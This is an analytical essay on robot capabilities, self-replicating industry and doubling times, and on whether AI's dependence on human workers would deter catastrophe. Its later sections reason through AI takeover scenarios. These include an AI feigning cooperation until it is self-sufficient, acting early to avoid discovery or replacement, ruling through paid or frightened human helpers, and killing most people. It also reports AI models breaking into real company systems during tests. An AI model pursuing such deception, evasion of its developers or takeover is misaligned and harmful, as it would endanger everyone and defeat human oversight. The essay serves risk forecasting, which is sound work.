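A reader of the article replied that an AI that had gone through an intelligence explosion should be able to control existing robots at least as well as a person can after a few hours of practice. That seems right, and it would immediately make a large range of simple work possible. It wouldn't help with jobs that human operators can't do because the robot's hand is too weak or has too little sense of touch.

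Hands are also improving. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that AgiLink, a spin-off from the robot maker AgiBot, has built more than 15,000 dexterous hands and now offers one that senses touch over its whole surface. Such a hand could record much of the data Brooks wants if it lasts long enough, but in his experience no hand with jointed fingers had been strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

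Software and bodies can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. In the online discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software*, one participant argued that perfect software could do many jobs with cheap hardware, and that today's robots need better sensors, custom grippers and carefully arranged workplaces because their software is poor. Lee similarly argues that if robots were cheap and reliable but had clumsy hands, people could fit equipment with bigger knobs.

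### Reliability, batteries and repair

Small failure rates matter as much for robots as for a chain of hired errands. If a job has 100 steps and every one has to work, the chance of finishing is:

chance of finishing = (reliability of each step)^100

| Reliability of each step | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

The calculation assumes that the robot gets one try at each step. If it notices a failure and tries again, with the same 99% chance of success, it fails both times in only one of 10,000 steps. Noticing and correcting mistakes can therefore help as much as making a hundred times fewer of them. Better software could help a lot with this, as long as the mistakes are reversible, like dropping a towel rather than a glass.

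Lee is more worried about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He mentions a robot's elbow motor that wears out in a week. Software can't replace the motor, though it might make it last longer by moving the arm more gently.

Suppose that a robot breaks down after every 100 hours of work, and that other robots need 20 hours to repair it. Then:

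share of work spent on repairs = hours per repair ÷ working hours between breakdowns = 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

The robots spend a fifth of their time keeping the fleet running. If they broke down every 40 hours, repairs would take half their time, and if they broke down every 20 hours, repairs would take all of it. If they ran for 1,000 hours between breakdowns, repairs would take only 2%. These figures leave out the work of making spare parts.

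Software causes part of this burden. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, so a 20-hour repair might take a human technician four hours. A controller that doubled the robots' speed would halve the share of their time spent on repairs. But the robots would also need to be able to do the repairs, and replacing a small motor and reconnecting its cables is much closer to wiring a PC than to folding towels.

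Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. This argument is stronger for the fastest robots in their range, which are three times slower than a person and would do almost seven hours of human work in that time, nearly a full shift. The slowest, which are ten times slower, would do only two hours.

Batteries further limit how much robots can work. The best four-legged robots run for up to two hours on a charge. If a humanoid also worked for two hours and then spent one hour charging, it could work for only 16 hours a day. Batteries would be less of a problem in a factory, where robots could plug in or swap batteries, than when repairing a broken power line on a mountainside.

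The cost of a robot's work also depends on how long the robot lasts. According to figures from the research firm IDC in Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026), the average price of a humanoid fell from $37,000 to $29,600 in the first half of 2026. At the lower price, a robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day and lasts three years costs about $4 per hour of human work it replaces, before electricity and repairs. If it wears out after six months, it costs about $24 per hour.

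Lee's favourite example of slow progress is a much simpler machine, Starship's delivery robot, which is a box on wheels that carries lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. He saw these robots working well at an American university six years before the discussion and expected them to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of work, and that delivering lunches isn't very profitable. A robot that works won't necessarily become common soon, although companies would have more reason to hurry if it made something as valuable as AI chips.

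Humanoids also stay upright by making rapid, powerful movements, and can hurt people nearby if they fall. Brooks advises staying at least three metres away from a full-sized one. The danger is a serious obstacle to using them in homes and hospitals, but it would matter much less in a factory where no people worked.

### What humanoids were doing in late 2026

Makers are now building humanoids in large numbers, but counts vary. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one count of 19,100 and another of more than 22,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone above 40,000. The counts may differ partly because they use different definitions of a humanoid.

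The count of 22,000 comes from Counterpoint Research, whose *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) attributes more than 60% of shipments to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehouses for 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total. Makers shipped another 16,000 robots in the third quarter. According to IT之家, most of the growth came from places such as theme parks and shops, while factories and warehouses were still testing the robots. One chain of automated pharmacies had moved from a trial to daily operation.

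These figures support Cotra's view of what is missing now. Companies can make tens of thousands of humanoids a year for about the price of a car each, so a shortage of bodies isn't keeping them out of factories. Many buyers want them for research or for collecting training data, as we would expect if the software were unfinished. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000 installations in 2025, and shipments in the first nine months of 2026 were more than double that.

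But a robot that greets visitors at a theme park doesn't need strong hands, and it can go back to the maker when it breaks. Lee also wanted to see lower costs and easier repairs. Prices have fallen, but shipment figures don't show how often the robots break down or how long they last. AgiBot, which had built 20,000 robots by September, told the Global Times that maintaining them over the long term was a separate challenge from building them (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

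If today's robot bodies were good enough for most work, companies in rich countries could pay people in poorer ones to steer humanoids in their factories. This doesn't seem to have become a large business, which suggests that the bodies or the controls still have serious limits, though it may just be too expensive. If a steered robot takes five times as long as a person to do the same work, a remote operator paid $4 an hour would cost $20 for each hour of ordinary work, plus the cost of the robot. An AI that cost $1.10 an hour, like the most expensive copy of Kimi K2.6 in the earlier calculation, would cost $5.50. Software as good as a human operator could therefore make some existing robots worth using even if it didn't make them any faster.

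Even with software that let them do any manual job, today's humanoid robots would replace roughly the workforce of one large company. Makers shipped about 54,000 humanoids in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, by Counterpoint's counts. If all of them still work and can run for 20 hours a day, they would do the work of about 13,500 people on eight-hour shifts at a tenth of human speed, or about 135,000 at full human speed. Better software would also make other robots more useful, including the more than one million in Amazon's warehouses, but most of those can do only the kind of work they were built for.

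## Once robots work, how fast could machines build more machines?

Without people, running the mines, factories and power stations that AI depends on would take many millions of robots, but manufacturers have shipped only tens of thousands of humanoids. If robots could build more robots, their number could grow exponentially. The time needed to build enough of them would then depend mostly on the doubling time, which is how long a stock of machines takes to double.

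Davidson and Hadshar expect a network of factories in which machines make parts for other machines, until together they can make everything in the network, so no robot would have to copy itself alone. A humanoid needs motors, the motors need copper wire, and the wire needs a smelter, a mine and a power station. All of these have to multiply along with the robots.

### A machine in a sea of parts

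The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine could copy itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes his first version. The machine floats among spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. It picks up parts, throws back any the tape does not call for, and joins the right ones together. When the new machine is complete, the old one copies its tape into it and switches it on. Copying the tape avoids the need for a description that contains a description of itself, and so on for ever, which some people had argued such a machine would require.

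But the sea already contains all the parts. To show how much this matters, the NASA team imagined a robot that only has to put a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. It "reproduces" easily because somebody else has done nearly all the work. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that a system can make. The fuse robot's closure is almost zero, while the world economy's is 100%.

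The team also sketched a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who took part in the study, describe a 100-ton "seed" that would dig up lunar soil, extract metals from it, and make another 100 tons of machinery in a year. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90% to 96% closure (the share of its own needs that a factory can supply) was achievable. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

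Getting the last few percent of raw materials from soil would require processing much more of it. Freitas and Zachary estimate that processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery would give more than 90% closure in raw materials. Full closure would take 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery for their own design, which uses 18 chemical elements, and about 3,000 kilograms for a factory that uses the 84 elements in American industry.

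Suppose that an industry has to import 5% of each machine by mass. Then:

machines supported = imports ÷ imported share = 1 tonne ÷ 0.05 = 20 tonnes

If its suppliers can send 1,000 tonnes a year, the industry can build at most 20,000 tonnes of machines a year, however many it already has. It could triple in a year if it had 10,000 tonnes of machines, but grow by only 2% if it had a million. Reducing the imported share from 5% to 1% would raise the limit to 100,000 tonnes a year, but the industry still couldn't keep growing faster than its imports.

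For robots, the most important vitamin parts would probably be chips, which weigh very little. A robot industry could therefore make 99.9% of its own mass and still have to wait for chips from TSMC. Light parts are easy to stockpile, though, so a few years' supply of chips might keep the industry growing for a while.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly robots could double with today's machines, if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Their preferred method compares the value of factories with what they produce in a year. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes official data, puts American manufacturers' fixed assets at $5.46 trillion in 2022. Their value added, meaning the value of their output minus what they bought from other businesses, was $2.68 trillion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis'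 *Gross Domestic Product* figures. (Davidson and Hadshar print both numbers in billions, which doesn't change the ratio.)

doubling time = value of capital ÷ value added per year = 5.46 ÷ 2.68 ≈ 2 years

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Growth would be slower because factories can take more than a year to build and robots would have to replace people, who do about half of the work by cost, but automated factories could run day and night. They think these adjustments roughly cancel out or slightly favour faster growth. They also expect AI management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

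Official data support the figure for labour. American manufacturers paid their workers $1.25 trillion in 2022, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of employees* series. That was 47% of value added. But replacing those workers might not take much extra capital. American manufacturing employs about 13 million people. About 3.6 million robots could do the same work at human speed if they ran 20 hours a day, and at $100,000 each they would add only 7% to the industry's capital. At a third of human speed, three times as many robots would be needed, which would add about 20%.

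Running factories day and night would raise output less than one might expect, because many refineries, steelworks and chip factories already run that way. Chemicals, fuels, metals and electronics account for about half of manufacturing capital. If those industries couldn't add any hours and all the others tripled theirs, total output would only double.

Most of these factories also don't make machinery. A brewery can't make lathes, and machinery makers own only 6% of manufacturing capital. The $5.46 trillion leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that manufacturers depend on. But it includes software and past research, which a factory wouldn't have to build again.

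The simple ratio also ignores the work that new machines do before the doubling is complete. Freitas and Zachary calculate that annual output from lunar factories would reach about 50,000 tons after ten years if each factory made one complete copy a year, but about a million tons if every new machine started work immediately. By the same reasoning, capital that takes two years to produce its own value could double in about 17 months, before allowing for wear.

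The second method is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot does three times as much work by running day and night, and that good direction from AI doubles this. The robot would therefore do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price assumes the factory already exists. A manufacturer might spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production, but if robots double every year, half of the factories are less than a year old. The price of each year's robots would then have to cover about ten times as much of the factory cost. Building factories in weeks would also be extremely expensive. Davidson and Hadshar think both problems become manageable at a doubling time of about two years, during which a robot does $480,000 worth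 of work. They bring the doubling time back down to about a year by assuming that AI removes the cost of engineers and managers, which might be half the price of a robot.

The five-month figure depends heavily on how fast robots work. At a third of human speed for 20 hours a day, a robot would do $67,000 worth of work a year, even with the doubling for good direction, and take 18 months to pay for itself. Some humanoids already sell for around $30,000, much less than the $100,000 assumed here, but they can't do the work. The estimate also uses today's wages, although an extra hour of manual work would be worth less as robots multiplied and machine tools became the scarce input. Davidson and Hadshar rightly trust this method less than the first.

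Their two results both rely on AI making production much more efficient, so they are less independent than they look. The note's conclusion is also less precise than its headline figure. It says the first real doublings will probably take "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades".

### A test with the whole economy

A better test would include the mines and power stations and leave out the breweries. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (Binder, 2026) does this with the US government's input-output tables, which show what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Damon Binder added the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and replaced the workers with robots and computers. He then calculated how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made and had the best possible mix of industries.

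With $30,000 robots and factories running at the rate possible in a national emergency, the economy could grow at a continuous rate of 0.79 a year, doubling in under 11 months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories ran their current hours, doubling would take just over two years. Binder assumes no improvement in technology beyond automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* adds cheaper, short-lived equipment and production methods from earlier decades, and its central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months.

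These results make a doubling time of one or two years look physically possible, but they don't show that growth would start at that rate. Binder finds that the United States would need several years to shift from its present mix of industries to the fast-growing one. Reinvesting everything is also very different from what people do now. American manufacturers' capital grew 4% in 2023, including price changes, a pace at which it would double in 18 years. Binder expects doubling times of around two years with moderate saving.

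One reader asked who would buy all the extra goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others replied that countries in an arms race would have almost unlimited uses for more machines. An AI expanding its own supply chain wouldn't need customers, but it would need people's permission for as long as they owned the factories.

Delays matter more when growth is fast. If a machine has to wait before it starts producing, the economy loses all the growth it could have had from using those resources elsewhere. A simplified version of Binder's calculation shows the effect:

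growth rate × e^(growth rate × delay) = growth rate without delays

| Average delay before new capital produces anything | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| 3 months | 12 months |
| 18 months | 20 months |
| 3 years | 27 months |

Builders buy materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. A factory that takes six months to build belongs in the second row, and a chip factory that takes three years belongs in the third. If chip factories were the only ones that took this long to build, the economy as a whole would lose less time than the table shows.

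Binder doubts that chips would hold back growth much, because they are a small part of the capital and the industry could make up for long delays by building further ahead. Another commenter thought that chips could easily become the bottleneck, perhaps after several doublings. Building ahead would take a lot of confidence. If demand doubled every year and a chip factory took three years to build, companies would have to order enough factories today to meet eight times today's demand. In 2023 and 2024 the chip industry invested too little to keep up with demand that was growing much more slowly.

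### From 100,000 robots to 100 million

A stock of 100,000 robots that doubled every year would reach about 100 million in ten years, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

| Doubling time | Years from 100,000 to 100 million | Years to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 4 | 6 |
| 1 year | 10 | 13 |
| 2 years | 20 | 27 |
| 6 years | 60 | 80 |

In his discussion with Cotra, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with human-like abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots that are easy to repair. Growing from 100,000 robots to 100 million in that time would mean doubling every one to two years. Since Lee starts from a prototype, early growth would have to be even faster. He therefore roughly agrees with Davidson and Hadshar about how fast robots could multiply, and he disagrees with Cotra mainly about how soon there will be a robot worth multiplying.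 When Cotra asked whether people should extrapolate if production of good robots doubled every year, Lee agreed that manufacturing becomes quite predictable once it takes off, but he worried about robots that keep breaking down.

The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently, according to Davidson and Hadshar. That is slow, but it reflects companies' demand for robots as well as how fast factories could make them. Most of those robots could do only one kind of job. Humanoid shipments have more than doubled in a year, but from a tiny base, and people still make the robots.

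The first 100 million humanoid robots might not require machines to replicate. Binder notes that a humanoid needs much the same materials and parts as a car, and the world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year. If carmakers switched a tenth of that capacity to robots, making one robot in place of each vehicle, they could make 9 million a year and reach 100 million in about 11 years without building more factories. Self-replication matters more after that, when robot production has used up the spare capacity of industries that people built.

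### How learning speeds things up

Robots would probably get cheaper as factories made more of them. In many industries, cost falls by roughly the same percentage every time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. Davidson and Hadshar compare estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve the cost: about three for the whole economy, 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries, and only 0.2 for computer chips. They expect robots to need between one and five doublings.

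They then assume that halving the cost of a robot halves the doubling time. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and cost halves after every three doublings. Each doubling then takes 21% less time than the one before, and the first ten take 4.4 years. Even if the doublings continued forever, they would take less than five years in total. This meets the first condition in Ord's theorem for growth that reaches infinity by a finite date, so something has to stop the doubling times from shrinking indefinitely.

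The last column below assumes that no doubling can take less than six months, for example because of construction and transport.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for ten doublings | With a six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 10 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 6.4 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 5.9 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 5.5 years |

With the minimum, the learning rate hardly matters, because physical delays soon take over. But even slow learning reduces ten years to about six.

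Recent prices give a rough idea of how quickly humanoid robots actually get cheaper as more are made. The average price fell 20% in the first half of 2026, while the total number made since the start of 2025 rose from about 16,000 to 38,000. At that rate, the total has to double nearly four times to halve the price. But the data cover only six months, and buyers may have just chosen smaller models.

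A bigger problem with applying the robots' learning curve to the whole industry is that older products should get cheaper more slowly. Humanoids are new, so doubling the total ever made is easy. People have been making steel and machine tools for well over a century, so each doubling takes much longer. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a slower learning curve for some other kind of equipment could limit the whole industry's growth. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, reports that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and that decades of engineering have barely changed this ratio.

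### Land, energy, ore and heat

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that Earth could support 100 trillion humanoids. They assume that the robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet, or 10,000 terawatts, and that each would need 100 watts, like a human body. Reaching that number from 100,000 robots would take 30 doublings. With typical learning curves, the doubling time would have fallen to a few hours by the end.

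Land would probably run out much sooner. Binder's solar panels deliver about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so covering all the land on Earth would provide 6,000 terawatts, and covering a tenth of it would provide 600. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, so unless industry used energy more efficiently, it could double only about five times on a tenth of the land and eight times on all of it. If cost halved every three doublings, eight doublings would shorten a one-year doubling time to about eight weeks. The robots could double many more times because they start as a small part of industry, but the factories and mines that supply them could not.

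Solar panels also take energy to make. If a panel needs a year to generate the energy that went into making it, a solar-powered economy can't grow faster than a continuous rate of 100% a year, which would double it about every eight months. Binder finds that with present-day solar panels and no fossil fuels, the whole economy would take about 17 months to double, compared with 7 months for a similar economy that burned fossil fuels.

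Better panels could raise this limit a lot. Binder designs a system with batteries made mostly of iron ore and a thin plastic solar film that rolls out over the ground and lasts for one year instead of 25. In about ten days, the system would generate as much energy as was used to make it. Including the factories, the delays and up to twelve days of transport between steps, he estimates that its fastest doubling time is between about ten days and a month. Nobody has built such a system. It needs a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make at scale, and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours.

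Cheap energy wouldn't make the rest of the economy double in weeks. In Binder's model of today's technology, making energy completely free only shortens the economy's doubling time from about 7 months to 5.5, because steel and machine tools then become the limit. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be slower still, but finds them harder to analyse than power or mining.

Ore would limit growth less than oil at first. Binder expects that as the best deposits run out, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines will need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, but this would barely slow growth. Building four times today's stock of capital with present methods, however, would use up most of the world's oil reserves, so industry would need substitutes after about two doublings.

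His solar power system would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, though seawater contains plenty of iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. At 1,000 terawatts, the system would need 884 million tonnes of copper, close to present reserves of 980 million. Reserves aren't a hard limit, because they include only what companies can profitably mine at today's prices. But the amounts needed here are for the power system alone, and the robots and factories would need copper too.

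Nuclear power could avoid the shortage of land, but all the energy it released would end up as heat. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Adding 1% to that, or 1,200 terawatts, would eventually warm the planet by about 2°C, assuming the climate responded as it does to greenhouse gases. This is about 67 times the power the world uses now, so industry would reach it after about six doublings. Solar panels add less heat because they use sunlight that was arriving anyway, although dark panels absorb more of it than the bright sand they cover. Even an AI that didn't care about people and accepted a hotter planet would need to cool its chips.

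### Flies, rats and molecular machines

Living things replicate much faster than factories. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about a week and can lay dozens of eggs a day, so a population with plenty of food can double in days. Rats can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take these doubling times as rough guides to how fast machines could eventually multiply. They chose animals over bacteria, which can double in hours, because bacteria might be too simple to carry out complicated instructions. They expect smaller machines to replicate faster, partly because small objects have more surface for their weight and can take in materials more quickly.

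Cotra thinks tiny, partly biological machines could be a shortcut to self-sufficient AI. A superintelligence in a data centre might direct people and robots to make them in laboratories, without waiting for millions of humanoid robots. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find something, but he thinks a completely new kind of technology might take decades.

The flies show that matter can copy itself in days, but like von Neumann's machine, they rely on a supply of ready-made parts. Their food contains amino acids and vitamins that other organisms have already made, so a fly's closure is low. Flies also can't follow instructions, smelt copper or make chips. To replace an industry, tiny replicators would have to build the machines that build everything else, including the AI's hardware.

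Algae are a better comparison for closure, because they need little more than light, water, carbon dioxide and minerals. Binder notes that the fastest can double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity, form large, strong structures or send energy over long distances. They also double more slowly as they become crowded. A pond that stores 3% of average sunlight adds about 26 grams of dry algae per square metre a day. At that rate, 5 grams on a square metre could double within hours, but a kilogram would take more than a month.

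Molecular machines might avoid some of these weaknesses, but they would still need energy. Binder calculates that if they stored power overnight and sent it across a country, they would take weeks to double, like his plastic solar panels. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days for energy production. These limits apply to how fast such machines could multiply once they existed, not to how long it would take to invent them.

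In July 2026, Epoch AI called biological growth rates weak evidence because people can choose whichever organism suits their argument. It wants researchers to choose a technology, specify what AI can do and what equipment it controls, and estimate how long development would take. The only public example it could think of was Binder's work on energy. A similar study of molecular machines would have to count the laboratory experiments that must happen one after another.

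## Would needing people stop an AI from causing a catastrophe?

Until machines can build and repair each other without help, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity, and nobody would replace its chips as they failed. This seems to give it a strong reason to keep people alive. In steps, the argument is:

1. An AI needs electricity, repairs and eventually new chips.
2. People still do essential parts of that work.
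3. If everyone died, the AI would sooner or later stop running.
4. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running to achieve them.
5. So an AI with long-term goals won't kill everyone until machines can do the work instead.

Cotra uses this reasoning in her January 2026 essay on self-sufficient AI, where she writes that AIs which wiped out humanity too early would be "taking themselves down with us". The reasoning rules out only an AI killing everyone, and only if the AI understands what it depends on and cares what happens later.

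### What managing without people would take

Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI covers the AI systems and the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, which together must be able to keep making more copies of the AI indefinitely without people. Knowing how to run a power station through robots wouldn't be enough if nobody had put robots in the power stations, because the AI might not be able to get them there before the grid failed. The machines would also have to find new materials as the old ones ran out, and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

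Later in 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three thresholds on the way to full automation, each based on what would happen to an industry's output if all the people left. In farming, output would fall to zero, because tractors and harvesters would sit idle. The table gives her rough timings for AI research.

| Threshold | What happens if all the people leave | AI research |
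|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls, perhaps by a lot, but doesn't stop | Within about two years |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would if the AIs left | About two years after that |
| Supremacy | Output rises | Within another year |

AI has already passed the last threshold in chess, where a person who joins a chess computer today only slows it down. Cotra thinks that if all the human AI researchers left, teams of AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks, though she wouldn't be very surprised if they could already make some progress. It would be hard to find out, because no company would hand over its research to AIs that could barely do it.

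She applies the same thresholds to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, from power stations to chip factories. She expects the AIs that emerge from automated research to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Reaching the production thresholds would then mostly require building enough robots and other machines and installing them in enough places. She thinks that by the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI could easily take over the world if it wanted to.

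Barely reaching adequacy in production would not be enough to keep all of today's AI running. Suppose that machines alone could make 5% as many chips as people and machines now make together. Since the latest year's chips provide about 60% of all computing power, the machines would add 3% of today's total each year. If 10% of chips failed every year, which is about the most that Meta's figures suggest, the total would shrink until failures matched production:

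stable stock = yearly production ÷ yearly failure rate = 3% ÷ 10% = 30% of today's

So the AI population could survive at about a third of its present size if the machines could also keep the power on. They would then have to expand production to meet Cotra's definition.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to do so within ten (by early 2036). In a discussion with Cotra, Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

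Cotra's forecast depends on companies automating the physical supply chain while AI becomes much more intelligent. She thinks they will do this because it is profitable, and that AI companies could buy or replace suppliers that move too slowly. In her later timings, AI reaches research supremacy around 2031. For her ten-year forecast to come true, AI and robots would then have to be installed throughout the supply chain in about five years.

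Other forecasters expect the research part to go at least as fast. In an early 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that could do all of a leading company's programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. That would bring research parity closer, but such an AI still couldn't replace an electrical transformer.

Even if a good robot prototype took ten years, Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for mass production would make robots common in 20 to 30 years. His median is 50 years, so it must allow for other delays. One is the small share of each job that machines can't do. Another is that replacing the human body might take a completely different technology. Lee compares this to flight, where engineers have built airliners but still can't build anything that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Human cells also repair themselves,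 which steel and plastic can't do.

Suppose robots had to replace 30 million people. If they worked at human speed for 20 hours a day, about 12 million could do the work. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* uses the growth of comparable products to estimate that output could double every 10 to 16 months for mature robot designs, and faster for four-legged ones. If makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, they will have made 12 million by the end of 2033. If the robots work at a third of human speed, there won't be enough of them until 2035.

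Cotra's ten years are therefore possible, but only if growth continues at this pace and the robots are good enough. A shortage of precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, could also interrupt that growth. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of reducers currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. At that rate, 12 million would take 24 years, so reducer makers would have to expand well before 2030. New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. None of this requires a breakthrough, so Lee's 10% within 20 years looks too low if a good robot arrives soon, but he could easily be right if it doesn't arrive for 15 years.

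### Catastrophes that could come sooner

Cotra says that AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while people still did important physical work. Dictators depend on farmers and power-station workers, who could bring down the government by stopping work. But this only works if enough of them agree, and a ruler can reward those who carry on. An AI could do the same, and many workers might not even know they were working for it, because their jobs and wages would look normal.

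An AI that depends on some people may also not depend on everyone, and step 5 protects only the people it needs. Thirty million workers are less than 0.4% of the 8.3 billion people alive. Even if each of them needed nine others to grow their food, treat their illnesses and teach their children, the total would be under 4%. An AI that killed most of the rest would still take a huge risk, because the supply chains would probably collapse too.

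The AI also might not have to be fully self-sufficient when people died. It would need only enough robots, spare parts and power to become self-sufficient before its supplies ran out. If it needed 12 million robots, had 1.5 million and could double them every year, it would have enough after three years. At a failure rate of 10% a year, 73% of its chips would still work by then. Data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, so with everyone else's demand gone, a few hydroelectric dams and solar farms might be enough. Doubling the robots would be the hard part, because the first 1.5 million would have to do the most urgent repairs for an entire industry while also building more robots. An AI might reasonably decide not to take that risk, but extinction could come a few years before Cotra's milestone.

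A patient AI could cooperate with people until it no longer needed them. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce AIs with strange purposes and little use for people. If they are right, people would be useful to such an AI only while it depended on them. But waiting would be risky for the AI, because its developers might discover its plans or replace it with a newer model. This could lead it to act early, though it would probably try to gain control rather than kill the people who run its power stations.

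Some AIs might not care about surviving. An AI whose only goal is to finish a task by Friday has no reason to care whether anyone makes chips next year. An AI could also be wrong about its situation. When Claude models broke into real companies' systems during Anthropic's tests in 2026, they had been told that they were in a simulation. An AI that believed a real power grid was simulated would have no reason to worry about losing its own electricity if it attacked the grid. And if a person used an AI to design a pandemic virus, the virus could kill people whether or not the AI kept running afterwards.

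### How many people does AI need?

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. She wants to know how quickly that number will fall, because it affects how an AI could take over. An AI that needs a million people needs whole industries to cooperate, while one that needs a thousand or a few hundred might manage with a small group of willing helpers or frightened captives.

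Paying 30 million people $40,000 a year would cost $1.2 trillion, while paying a thousand people a million dollars each would cost $1 billion, about 5% of what a gigawatt of Vera Rubin chips could earn in a year at Nebius's price. A thousand people could also live in one place, where the AI or its human allies could guard them.

Lee points out that if an AI needed only a thousand people for physical work, it could replace them with robots that broke down every week, as long as it kept replacing the robots. That would take about 52,000 robots a year, roughly as many humanoids as makers will ship in 2026, and would cost about $1.5 billion. Replacing 30 million people in the same way would take more than 1.5 billion robots a year. The last thousand jobs might therefore disappear much faster than the first ten million, provided that robots could do them for even a week.

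Lee doesn't expect the number of people the AI needs to fall that far, because the jobs are spread over so many mines, forests and telephone poles. He isn't sure whether it would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. People's bargaining power would also depend on how easily the AI could replace each of them. A thousand people who could do each other's jobs by following instructions through an earpiece would have little. If each one were the only person who knew how to adjust a particular machine, any of them could threaten to stop the supply of chips.

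Cotra's proposed map of the jobs at TSMC would extend to the whole supply chain, including the workers, machines and power stations needed for an AI population of millions, and would show how many people could die without affecting it. Clara Collier, who led the discussion with Lee, thought this would be difficult because chips and electricity depend on so many other products that it's hard to say where the AI supply chain ends and the rest of the economy begins. It's unclear, for example, whether the count should include the farmer who feeds the person who repairs the mining truck.

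One way around this would be to measure how long each part of the chain could run without people. A chip factory could record how often someone has to touch a machine, and a power company could record how long a station runs between visits. Strikes and pandemic lockdowns also provide some evidence, although managers usually keep the most important workers on site. A job that somebody has to do every hour makes an AI far more dependent on people today than one that can wait five years. Cotra expects a confusing period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody can tell whether AI needs them.

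### Lee's case that people keep physical control

Around 2023, Lee argued in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that intelligence alone is not enough to control the world, and that a rogue AI would start with none of the workers, infrastructure and natural resources it would also need. Few if any robots could repair power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failed servers.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had already argued in the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs might not need bodies to be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the Internet. He thought we should worry about them, and about AIs in the same position.

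Lee replied to this in the comments under his essay by asking how an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers would build an army. A big factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise that they were making killer robots, and some would report it. On a remote island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, which might take years, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make plenty of guns but not the heavy weapons needed to win a world war.

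Lee also doubts that a superintelligence would be extraordinarily persuasive. He argues that people are easiest to persuade face to face and by someone they trust, while an AI starts with no friends and can't meet anyone in person. If a stranger started asking a company's employees oddly specific questions, the company would probably warn them not to answer.

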